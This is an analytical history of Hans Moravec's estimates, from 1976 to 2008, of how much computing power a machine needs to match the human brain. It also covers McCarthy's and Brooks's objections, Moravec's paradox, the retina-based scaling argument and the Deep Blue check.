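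He started with the LSI-11, a small processor that sold for under $500 in large quantities. With another $500 of memory, it made a computer "somewhat less powerful" than the PDP-10. A million of these would cost a billion dollars in 1976, which fits his later recollection of imagining an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion. After a thousandfold fall in prices, the same power would cost a million dollars, so human-equivalent computing would be within reach in about 1986.

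The forecast failed by a wide margin. The table sets Moravec's figures beside some of the cheapest computers in Nordhaus's data:

| Year | Computer | MIPS | Price | MIPS for a million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | LSI-11 with memory, by Moravec's figures | just under 1 | $1,000 | just under 1,000 |
| 1977 | Apple II | 0.08 | $3,500 | 23 |
| 1986 | Moravec's forecast | – | – | about 1,000,000 |
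| 1986 | Compaq Deskpro 386 | 4 | $7,400 | 540 |
| 2001 | IBM NetVista | 2,140 | $1,340 | 1,600,000 |

Nordhaus's prices are in 1998 dollars, so the older machines cost less at the time, by up to a factor of three. In 1986 a million dollars bought less than a thousandth of the power that Moravec had expected. A million dollars didn't buy a million MIPS until about 2000, and by then he had raised his estimate of the power needed to match the brain by a factor of 100.

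Moravec was wrong partly because he expected a boom. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* finds that the MIPS available per dollar have grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s, or a hundredfold in ten years. Moravec had this long-run trend right but mistakenly added another factor of ten. A thousandfold rise in ten years means a doubling every year, a pace he later dated to the late 1990s. His starting point was also too optimistic, because he used the bulk price of a bare processor and the LSI-11 was probably much slower than he thought. Nordhaus rates the PDP-11/70, a far larger machine from the same family, at only 0.4 MIPS.

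At the end of the 1970s, when an Apollo project for AI no longer seemed likely, Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach the necessary power in about twenty years. This forecast was accurate. By 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers could run at a few million MIPS, though nobody was using them to imitate a brain.

A million processors also have to exchange data. Moravec devoted much of the essay to a network, based on a design by the engineer Kenneth Batcher, that would let any processor send a message to any other. It sorts the messages by destination and priority, delivers the most urgent one to each processor, and notifies the other senders that theirs did not get through. He calculated that a network for 1,024 processors would need about four extra chips for each and deliver a message in one or two microseconds. A network for a million would need about thirteen extra chips for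 each and take three to six microseconds. In theory, this design avoided the slow communication that later spoiled his experiments with the Connection Machine. Nobody had built such a network on this scale, and he admitted that his plans for programming it were half-baked.

### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, whom Moravec had thanked in the acknowledgements, doubted the essay's conclusions. He replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), in a file dated 29 May 1976, less than three weeks after the essay. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI could produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".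 The "perhaps" suggests that even McCarthy was less sure about vision than about intelligence.

McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. Moravec had mainly argued that more power was the faster way to proceed, and had called the search for methods that needed less of it honourable but slow. The two men were therefore closer on what to do next than their theories suggest. McCarthy could have supported buying faster computers as a convenience while denying that intelligence required them.

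McCarthy also objected to the biology. Animals have neural nets because they evolved, he pointed out, and evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer could. He thought that the idea of intelligent warfare between sperm whales and giant squid was "far out". Moravec had written that modern man is probably not the most intelligent individual animal on the planet, and McCarthy answered that he probably is. (In the next version Moravec changed "probably not" to "perhaps not". He kept the whales and squid.)

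On the airplane argument McCarthy was blunt. The statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known was "simply false".

### One picture in two days

McCarthy's last comment used Moravec's own numbers to support this. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time and storage. If seeing a picture takes a thousand operations and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, it should finish the picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. The newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. McCarthy observed that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should be able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision if he really had one.

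This is the strongest point in the comments because it offers a way to tell a slow computer from a poor program. If a program cannot describe a single photograph after running for two days, the computer's slowness does not explain the failure. The figure of 160,000 seconds also leaves out Moravec's reduction for skipping unnecessary operations, from 1.6 million to 100,000. With that reduction, the job would take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. McCarthy thought the reduction should be larger still.

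Moravec could partly answer this by pointing to storage. The PDP-10's main memory held 9.4 million bits, and a picture of a million pixels at 8 bits each would nearly fill it, leaving little room for intermediate results. In 1976 he mentioned that a picture of that size might not fit. A disk could have held the rest, but the program would have taken longer.

He gave a better answer, without mentioning McCarthy, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a version of the essay for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program did as little computation as possible but still took several minutes for each image. To test whether a change helped, he often had to process tens of images, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower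 and stretched each test to days or weeks, so he could not reasonably try them.

On this account, researchers need speed to find the program as well as to run it. The same calculation applies to McCarthy's example. One run of 160,000 seconds is easy to arrange, but developing the program might take a thousand runs, which would fully occupy a PDP-10 for five years or a KL-10 for one. This is a good defence of the view that slow computers were holding back research. It also supports part of McCarthy's case, since someone who still needs a thousand experiments does not yet have a known solution. Moravec nevertheless repeated the claim about known solutions, word for word, in 1978.

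Later experience supports both men to some extent. A 1-MIPS machine with enough storage could run ResNet-152, the image classifier in Carlsmith's example, on one picture in about 10,000 seconds, the same as the discounted figure above. ResNet-152 only sorts pictures into categories, which is much less than human vision does, but no program of the 1970s could do that with ordinary photographs. McCarthy was right that a slow machine could have given an impressive demonstration with the right program. But nobody could have produced this program by the same method on a PDP-10, because training would have taken about 300,000 years.

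In 1998 Moravec used slow demonstrations as evidence himself. He estimated that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, partly because programs had already done it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. For much more elaborate tasks, he wrote, "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small". That reply is stronger for his later estimates than for the one McCarthy criticised. One second of human performance would take a 1-MIPS machine about three years if the whole brain needs 100 million MIPS, but less than twelve days at the 1976 figure of a million MIPS.

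### What changed by 1978

The *Analog* version kept both derivations and the price forecast. Most of its new material on computing power already appears in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES* (Moravec, 1977), a September 1977 draft that combines the two essays. The draft includes a chart that ranks animals and machines by computing power, with the sperm whale above the human. The chart puts a bee, which has a million neurons, at about 10⁹ bits per second, a hundred times the PDP-10 and close to the fastest supercomputers of the time.

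Moravec also corrected his calculation of the least energy that physics allows for each bit, lowering it by about 30%, but his conclusion stayed the same. The brain used about 10⁸ times the minimum and the PDP-10 about 10¹⁸ times, but the best new logic gates were already as efficient as neurons. He took this to mean that known kinds of components could match the brain using the same amount of power, if someone worked out how to connect them.

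For *Analog* he added a section on the future. If software kept pace with hardware, he supposed, machines that thought as well as people would appear in about ten years and cost as little as a pocket calculator fifteen years after that. He also imagined a surgeon replacing a patient's brain with computer programs, about a hundred neurons at a time, while the patient stayed awake. His estimate of 1 TRIPS would allow only 25 instructions per second for each of 40 billion neurons, far too few to follow them individually, so each program would have to reproduce what its group of neurons did with much less computing.

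In the new introduction, Moravec reported some evidence that speed helped. In March 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. He also described the gap more narrowly than before, writing that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people "in those functions for which humans are specially wired". He wrote that the tasks that had proved hardest to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning.

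## The 1980s argument that seeing and moving need the most computing

By 1978 Moravec had noticed that the tasks people do most naturally were the hardest to automate. In the 1980s he looked to evolution for the reason. In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he observed that nearly all natural systems with the kind of abilities AI researchers wanted were large mobile animals. He argued by analogy that roving vehicles were on the direct path to human equivalence. In *Robots That Rove* (1985) he wrote that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility", because a moving animal meets challenges and opportunities that a stationary organism does not.

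The best-known version of the argument is in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old (quoted in Arvind Narayanan, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, 2026). This observation is now called Moravec's paradox, though he was not the first to make it. Allen Newell wrote in 1983 that a "myth" to much the same effect had grown up in the field.

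### From evolution to computing power

The explanation in *Mind Children* is that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older and mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the argument more fully. People and their ancestors survived by seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and competition made large parts of the brain efficient at both. The skill goes unnoticed because every human being and most animals have it. Rational thinking is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec held that the parts of the brain devoted to it are not well organised. People seemed good at it because, until recently, nothing else could do it.

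How well brain tissue is organised for a task affects how much computing a machine needs to do the same task. If the tissue already works about as well as such tissue can, a programmer has little waste to cut and must supply roughly as much computing as the tissue does. A machine can match tissue that is badly suited to its task with far less. On these premises, seeing and moving take far more computing to reproduce than reasoning does, so a computer fast enough to see and move like a person would have more than enough power to reason like one.

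By Moravec's rough estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. His example for arithmetic was William Shanks, who spent several years calculating π to 707 digits by hand. Shanks finished in 1873, but a mistake had spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. For chess, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players as long as someone typed in the moves. The only machines then available for finding and moving the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

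### A brain rewired for arithmetic

The imaginary rewired brain in Moravec's *Robots, After All* illustrates how badly arithmetic uses nerve tissue. Its 10 billion arithmetic circuits give it a total speed of

10¹⁰ circuits × 10² calculations per second = 10¹² calculations per second.

A 1-MIPS machine does 10⁶ calculations per second, and a brain rewired for arithmetic would do 10¹², a million times as many. An ordinary person adds about one digit per second, so adding two 10-digit numbers takes about ten seconds, a rate of 0.1 calculations per second. The 1-MIPS machine is therefore 10⁷ times faster than the person, and rewiring would make the same brain tissue 10¹³ times faster at arithmetic.

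The figure of 10 billion circuits is a high estimate. It leaves a brain of 86 billion neurons with about nine neurons per circuit, whereas an electronic circuit that adds 10-digit numbers uses well over a hundred logic gates. If each circuit took a hundred neurons, the brain would have 860 million circuits, and its advantage over the 1-MIPS machine would fall to a factor of about 86,000. One neuron can do more than one gate, so the true number of circuits could be anywhere between 860 million and 10 billion.

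The same article rates the brain as it is at 100 trillion instructions per second, a hundred times its figure for a brain rewired to do arithmetic. Both figures can be right only if nerve tissue doing its natural work provides a hundred times as much computing power as the same tissue rewired for arithmetic.

### Three claims under one name

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes Moravec's paradox as the observation that computers need "intense computational resources" for things people find easy, such as grasping an object or recognising emotions. The sentence from 1988 describes what programmers had and had not managed to do, and does not mention computing resources. People use the paradox to make at least three claims: that sensorimotor tasks are harder to program than reasoning, that they need more operations per second, and that they determine how much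 computing power a whole mind requires.

A task can be hard to program but take little computing to run, or the reverse. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game is short and easy to write, but no computer could finish running it. Recognising objects in photographs is closer to the opposite case. Training ResNet-152, which is how the program was found, took about a billion times as many operations as running it on one picture. Decades of trouble with cameras and blocks therefore show that vision is hard to program, but they are weak evidence about how many operations per second it needs.

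The quantity of data is better evidence. In *Ripples and Puddles* Moravec pointed out that eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, while a clerk handles a few simple symbols on a blank page. He granted that the belief that the hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing". A 1-MIPS computer that receives one megabyte a second can execute one instruction per byte, which is about enough to load the byte from memory. This argument doesn't depend on evolution, but it assumes that the program has to examine most of the data.

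### Brooks's case for cheap movement

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, rejected that assumption, though he agreed with Moravec about evolution. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates only 550 million years ago, while people have had writing for about 5,000 years. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" for a creature that can already move about and sense its surroundings, and that this older part of intelligence is "much harder". But he built robots to show how little computation moving and sensing required. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry, for example, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects under the control of a single chip with 256 logic gates.

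*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) argued that earlier robots had spent their computing on the wrong thing. It discussed three of them: Shakey at the research institute SRI, Hilare in Toulouse, and the cart that Moravec had worked on at Stanford. Each robot built an internal model of its surroundings, planned a route through the model and followed it. The robots could use the most powerful computers available, because the computers did not have to be on board, but they still ran excruciatingly slowly. Perception and model-building took much of the processing time, while planning and acting took relatively little. This suggests that seeing needs more computing than reasoning does, which could support Moravec's argument. Brooks thought the model was unnecessary. He held that "the world is its own best model", so a robot can look again instead of remembering. His own robots had layers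 of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors with little processing in between.

Brooks also drew support from a 1980s military project to build a self-driving land vehicle. The first programs tried to model the road ahead in three dimensions and produced absurd results. Two teams, at the contractor Martin Marietta and at Carnegie Mellon, were under pressure to give demonstrations, so they instead had their programs find the road in the picture and steer to stay on it. Both vehicles drove successfully.

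But following a road requires only a small part of what a person gets from looking at one. According to a standard AI textbook cited in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), Brooks's machines fail when they must combine sensor data over time in any complicated way, and they are hard to give a new task. The 2025 paper adds that recognising objects and combining several senses also seem hard to achieve without some central representation. In 1990, Brooks himself listed combining senses among the problems he still had to solve, along with getting more than a dozen behaviours to work together.

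Moravec's 1991 essay does not mention Brooks's approach, but two of its points could be used to answer it. Moravec wrote that the best robots had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. By that standard, insect-like behaviour on a very small computer is unsurprising. He also observed that the programs that worked relatively well in industrial vision, arm control and speech recognition all used "massive numerical computations". Other fashionable methods, such as expert systems and fuzzy logic, had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

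Brooks showed that a robot can sense and move with little computing. The amount needed depends on how much of the scene the robot has to understand, and his examples don't establish how much human-quality vision requires.

### Testing the evolutionary premises

Brooks doubted that evolution had optimised the brain so thoroughly. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he argued that evolution patches animals together from earlier working systems to meet the latest pressure. The digestive system and skeleton contain leftovers from earlier designs, and he expected the same of the nervous system. If he is right, programmers could cut waste from vision as well as reasoning, and matching a given amount of visual tissue would take fewer computer instructions than Moravec supposed.

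A skill's age alone is also a poor guide to how well evolution has designed it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, gives the counterexample of basic communication, which is quite old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that an old skill will be well designed only if it has been highly valuable for survival and reproduction for as long as it has existed, and an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its kind communicate badly. He admits a gap in this account, since hundreds of millions of further years will not improve a skill if evolution finds the best possible design quickly.

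*Mind Children* describes the sensory and motor parts of the brain as encoding a billion years of experience, but Erdil's figures make this hard to take literally. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte, and plants share a significant portion of it. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, at one byte each, holds 100,000 gigabytes. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some instincts, but it is far too small to set the individual synapses. Much of what a person knows about how to see must therefore be learned during their lifetime, as algebra is.

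The share of the brain that serves seeing and moving depends on whether it is measured by number of neurons or by weight. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which helps coordinate movement. These neurons are very small, and the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's weight.

Some brain tissue also does both kinds of work. In *Ripples and Puddles* Moravec suggested that people recognise written symbols in the way their ancestors identified berries and mushrooms, and that the ability to see shapes and symmetries guides geometric proofs. He wrote that clerical work is hard mainly because a clerk has to suppress so much other mental activity. This account is persuasive for long division but less so for reasoning in general, because a mathematician uses the same abilities that a clerk suppresses.

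The premise that reasoning needs little computing holds best for problems with fixed rules. Moravec himself grouped common sense with perception as needing a lot of computing, and gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Narayanan bases his main criticism on this limit to fixed rules. Reasoning programs of the 1970s, such as Shakey's planner STRIPS, worked only in narrow domains where every rule was specified. Outside those domains, reasoning requires common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it.

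Narayanan also objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for computers. Many tasks are easy for both, like judging how bright an image is, and many others are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these uninteresting and seldom discuss them. They mostly discuss tasks on which people and computers differ, so the paradox appears true because of how they choose their examples.

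This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against the narrower observation about seeing and moving, since researchers worked on those problems for decades and found them hard. In April 2026, *NeuroAI and Beyond* described AI as progressing rapidly in games, mathematics and language but still comparatively weak at real-time sensing, control and physical interaction.

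Object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) greatly improved it around 2012. Narayanan uses this to show that the paradox is a bad way to predict progress. He adds that researchers had most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, but that the breakthrough required graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. This last point supports Moravec's belief that slow machines were holding back computer vision, although the speed was needed mainly for training.

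### Structure, knowledge and better algorithms

Duch objected in 1998 that the right structure is necessary as well as speed, which applies to both reasoning and perception. He named several problems that he did not expect speed and memory to solve, including how to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and how to build up a store of common sense. Chess has a simple structure, a graph of positions and a search through it. Go needs a more complex structure, and everyday thinking needs one more complex still. Duch had a similar doubt about simulated brains, because researchers could model a few neurons well or many neurons crudely, but the crude models could not do the same job.

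Moravec replied with evidence from robots, as well as a comparison of mouse and human brains. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room. By 1998 they drove across the country, though he estimated that they still had no more computing power than an insect's brain. He considered faster processors the main cause of this progress. He also argued that evolution had reached human intelligence by small steps, each of them useful, so engineers could also find the necessary structures by trial and error, especially as they could study how biology had solved the same problems.

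Duch's point that someone has to find the structures is accepted in the reply. A comparison with the elephant also supports the opposite conclusion from the comparison with the mouse, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. The robots' programs improved along with their processors. In *Robots, After All* Moravec reports that in 1992 he found ways to cut the computing his three-dimensional mapping program needed by a factor of a hundred. That gain is as large as the rise in robot computers' speed from 1 to 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s.

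Erdil goes further than Duch and explains the paradox without appealing to a shortage of computing power. He assumes 100 trillion synapses that each fire 1 to 100 times a second, which gives the brain 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about the same as one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Over a billion seconds, or roughly the first thirty years of life, that adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations of learning. By his account, the leading AI systems of 2024 matched or exceeded the brain in computing for both training and running, and they learned from far more data. With equally good algorithms, they would have been superhuman. He infers that the brain has better algorithms for tasks that are both old and important for survival, namely perception and movement.

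Erdil's explanation is compatible with part of Moravec's. A worse algorithm can sometimes reach the same result by using more operations, so a computer may need a lot of speed to see well with its current methods, even if the brain's methods are efficient. But they differ over what is missing. On Erdil's account, a faster computer would help a clumsy robot only as far as extra operations can make up for a poor method. Moravec's defence, which dates back to the 1970s, was that researchers need fast computers to discover better methods.

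Moravec thought perception seems easy because everyone can do it. Erdil suggests instead that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average, and that strong evolutionary selection for an ability leaves little variation in it. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. If so, for equal amounts of training, AI should first take over the tasks with the widest gaps between people. Erdil expected mathematical research and software engineering to come before plumbing, car repair and surgery, though he called the whole picture speculative.

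### Whether seeing and moving set the total

Even if seeing and moving need a great deal of computing, they fix the total only if reasoning does not need more. Moravec's premises allow this in two ways. Reasoning may be a simple process that adds little to the cost. Or it may run on the machinery of perception, as his remarks about geometry suggest, and then a computer with human-level vision already has that machinery. The conclusion fails if human-level reasoning requires a large amount of computing that vision does not supply. Deep Blue is a warning here. By Moravec's own rating it used 3 million MIPS to beat one person at one game, which is 3% of his figure for the entire brain. (McCarthy would have blamed the program.)

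The total also depends on what the machine is supposed to do. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that physical intuition is not necessary for intelligence in general. A machine that only exchanges typed messages, as in Turing's imitation game, doesn't need the computing power to see or to catch a ball. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that highly abstract programs with humanlike intelligence might be possible on the computers of 2000, though he thought devising them could be superhumanly difficult. Seeing and moving can set the requirement only for a machine that must do everything a person does, the kind Moravec wanted to build.

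From 1988 on, Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up an estimate for the retina to the size of the brain, rather than by adding up the computing needed for separate tasks. He therefore assumed that tissue used for reasoning does as much computing for its size as tissue used for seeing. He justified this by arguing that all the brain's neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. If the parts used for reasoning are as badly organised as he believed, this method overestimates their computing power.

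## 1988 to 2004: Moravec's estimate from the retina, and its revision

For *Mind Children*, Moravec stopped counting switches in the brain and started from the retina, a piece of nerve tissue whose work he knew how to program. The retina processes the image at the back of the eye much as computer vision programs detect edges and movement in television pictures. The number of instructions a computer needs to do the retina's job would give him a rate for converting nerve tissue into computing. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the retina "a kind of Rosetta stone". It was also convenient to study because it lies at the edge of the brain, where physiologists can reach it even in living animals.

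### A thousand MIPS for the retina

The 1998 version of the argument describes how five kinds of neurons share the work. Light-sensitive cells feed horizontal cells, which spread widely, and bipolar cells, which are narrower. Amacrine cells connect these to one another, and ganglion cells send the results down the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image. Its signal indicates a difference in brightness between neighbouring places, which marks an edge, or between one moment and the next, which marks movement. Moravec thought the retina processed about ten of these million-point images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection of the same kind, so the retina's work comes to

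10⁶ points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. In 1991 Moravec compared this to the speed of a Cray 2, one of the world's leading supercomputers.

Anatomists can count the fibres, but the number of instructions per detection and the number of detections per second are less certain. *Brain limits*, a page on the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle's website, makes a similar calculation but assumes that each fibre's signal takes 100 additions and is updated 100 times a second instead of ten, which gives 10¹⁰ operations per second for the retina. Moravec's estimate for one detection was about 100 instructions in 1998, "a few hundred" in 2000 and at least 100 in 2008, yet his figure for the retina stayed at 1,000 MIPS or a little over. At 300 instructions per detection, it would be 3,000 MIPS, and his figure for the whole brain would also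 triple.

### Scaling by neurons, then by volume

In 1988 Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations per second (10 TRIPS), equal to 10,000 Cray 2s. He recalled in 2004 that he had scaled up from the retina by neuron count. To reach 10 TRIPS that way, the brain would need 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. But his 1998 figures, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, and so an estimate of 1 TRIPS, the same as in the 1970s. He later put the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's. A ratio of 10,000 is halfway between these two on a logarithmic scale, so the 1988 estimate looks more like a compromise between the two methods than the result of counting neurons alone.

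For his next book, *Robot* (1998), he used volume alone:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 TRIPS.

Moravec's reason, as he put it in 2004, was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He had defended this more fully in the peer commentary on his 1998 article, arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, and that both take the same materials and energy. Evolution should therefore have made brains that do as much useful computation as possible per cubic centimetre, however many neurons that takes. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

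This is a reasonable argument for not treating all neurons as equal. The cerebellum has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its weight, so it does most of the brain's computing if the estimate is based on neuron count and very little if it is based on volume. The argument is less convincing as a case for using volume, because a brain also contains blood vessels, supporting cells and long bundles of fibres that carry signals between regions, and these take up space whether or not they compute anything.

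The change also raised the amount of work that Moravec credited to each neuron. His estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina's 100 million neurons works out to 10 instructions per second each, while 100 million MIPS for the brain's 100 billion neurons works out to 1,000 each. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec also allowed several hundred thousand calculations per second for a group of several hundred neurons. At the retina's rate, such a group would get only a few thousand. The hundredfold difference per neuron comes entirely from the assumption that bigger neurons do proportionately more.

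### Measuring the retina again

Moravec published two different sets of measurements for the retina. This makes the ratio of volumes harder to check than it should be, since it depends only on the sizes of two objects.

In 1998 Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. His brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 would require a square retina only about 5.5 millimetres on each side.

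By 2000 Moravec had increased his figure for the retina's width to two centimetres, but he counted only a tenth of a millimetre of its thickness because he now compared the brain with the image-processing circuitry alone. Most of the remaining thickness consists of light-sensing cells. In the 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots*, he gives the circuitry's weight as 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier, and he rounds the resulting 75 million MIPS up to 100 million. But a disc of water of that width and thickness would have a volume of 0.031 cubic centimetres and weigh about 0.03 grams, which lowers the ratio to 48,000.

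The table applies each ratio to the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina.

| Basis of comparison | Retina | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain (TRIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, ratio stated in 1998 | – | 100,000 | 100 |
| Weight of circuitry, stated in 2008 | 0.02 g | 75,000 | 75 |
| Volume of circuitry, from the 2008 dimensions | 0.031 cm³ | 48,000 | 48 |
| Volume, from the largest 1998 dimensions | 0.05 cm³ | 30,000 | 30 |
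| Volume of the whole retina, from the 2008 dimensions | 0.16 cm³ | 9,500 | 9.5 |
| Neuron count, from the 1998 figures | 100 million neurons | 1,000 | 1 |

Leaving out the light-sensing cells is fair in itself, because a robot's camera does their job. But Moravec then compared the retina's remaining circuitry with the entire brain, including the tissue that only carries signals or supports other cells. Comparing the whole retina with the whole brain gives 9.5 TRIPS, almost the 1988 figure. The choice of what to count affects the estimate much more than rounding or measurement error does. In 2000 Moravec acknowledged the weakness of this step, calling it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

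### The memory estimate

Moravec's estimate of the memory required rose along with his estimate of the speed. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) gives the 1988 requirement as 10 trillion operations per second and 100 terabits, or 12.5 million megabytes. By 1998 he estimated 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The 1988 figure would allow one bit for each of the same number of synapses. Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 article, said that experience with computer models seemed to support the one-byte figure.

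Moravec's ratio of memory to speed for the brain hardly changed, from 1.25 megabytes per MIPS in 1988 to 1 megabyte per MIPS in 1998. The 1998 ratio matches a rule he had drawn from the history of computers. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million of each, supercomputers of 1990 a billion, and the largest machines of the late 1990s a trillion. He thought customers kept the two in step by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. He wrote that the rule "seems to hold for nervous systems too".

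He also listed machines that don't fit the rule. Audio and video processors and the controllers of high-performance aircraft have many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras and automatic data libraries have many megabytes for each MIPS. The ratio depends on how quickly a device has to respond. Moravec suspected that flying insects, which react a few times faster than people, have more MIPS than megabytes, and that plants might remember a great deal but process it slowly.

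The rule has exceptions in both directions, so the brain's fit with it only weakly supports either estimate. The fit is also partly circular because, as Moravec pointed out, people configure computers to respond at human speeds. If he had kept to one bit per synapse in 1998, the brain would have had only an eighth of a megabyte per MIPS, half the ratio of the first Macintosh, which he considered fast but cramped.

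### Insects, guppies, mice and machines

Moravec put animals and computers on a single chart, with speed on one axis and memory on the other. Each division stands for a thousandfold increase. Moravec (1998) explained in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* that an animal's position marks the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. He noted that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task.

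For a housefly he multiplied 100,000 neurons by 1,000 instructions per second, which gives 100 MIPS. That put the fly level with Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle. For larger animals he used the weight of the brain, at about 50,000 MIPS per gram in the 2000 article. His ratings changed over the years:

| Animal | MIPS in 1991 | MIPS in 2000 | MIPS in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | – | 1,000 | 10,000 |
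| Lizard (in 1991, "reptile") | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mouse | – | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Monkey | – | 5 million | 5 million |
| Human | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |

The first increase in the lizard's rating fits the tenfold rise in the human figure. The later changes are harder to explain, since Moravec kept his figure for the human brain the same between 2000 and 2008. He gave the weight of a guppy's brain as 0.1 grams. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, that comes to 5,000 MIPS, which is between his two ratings for the guppy. Over the same eight years, fast desktop computers went from about 1,000 MIPS to 10,000, so at both dates he could describe the latest machines as about equal to a guppy.

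These ratings make it possible to test the method against small animals long before computers reach human speed. Someone could build a robot with a guppy's MIPS and see whether it finds its way around as well as a guppy. The test works only if the guppy's rating stays the same while the robots improve.

### The Deep Blue check

Moravec's own check came from chess. Deep Blue had 256 special chips, directed by a computer with 32 processors, and examined 200 million positions per second. Ordinary chess programs on general-purpose computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so

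200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second,

or about 3 million MIPS. That is 1/30 of his figure for the brain. In May 1997 the machine narrowly beat Kasparov, who won the first game, lost the second, drew three and lost the last. Moravec reasoned that Kasparov, probably the best human player ever, might plausibly apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30. A brain of 100 million MIPS would then play about as well as Deep Blue, and he took the near-equal match as support for the estimate from the retina.

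Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was checking, and then judged the result plausible. Other estimates would have seemed plausible too. The 1988 figure of 10 million MIPS makes Kasparov about one-third efficient, which is believable for the best player in history. If the brain ran at 10 billion MIPS, he would be 1/3,000 efficient, and that is also believable because the brain evolved to do other things. Moravec rated human arithmetic at below a millionth of a MIPS, which implies an efficiency of less than one part in 100 trillion, so almost any fraction would look acceptable for chess.

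An estimate below 3 million MIPS would have failed this check. At the 1976 estimate of one million MIPS, for example, Kasparov would have had to play with three times his brain's total power. But the check assumes that nobody can play chess that well with less computing than Deep Blue used. If Kasparov's brain used a better method, as McCarthy would have expected, the match sets no lower limit on the brain's computing power.

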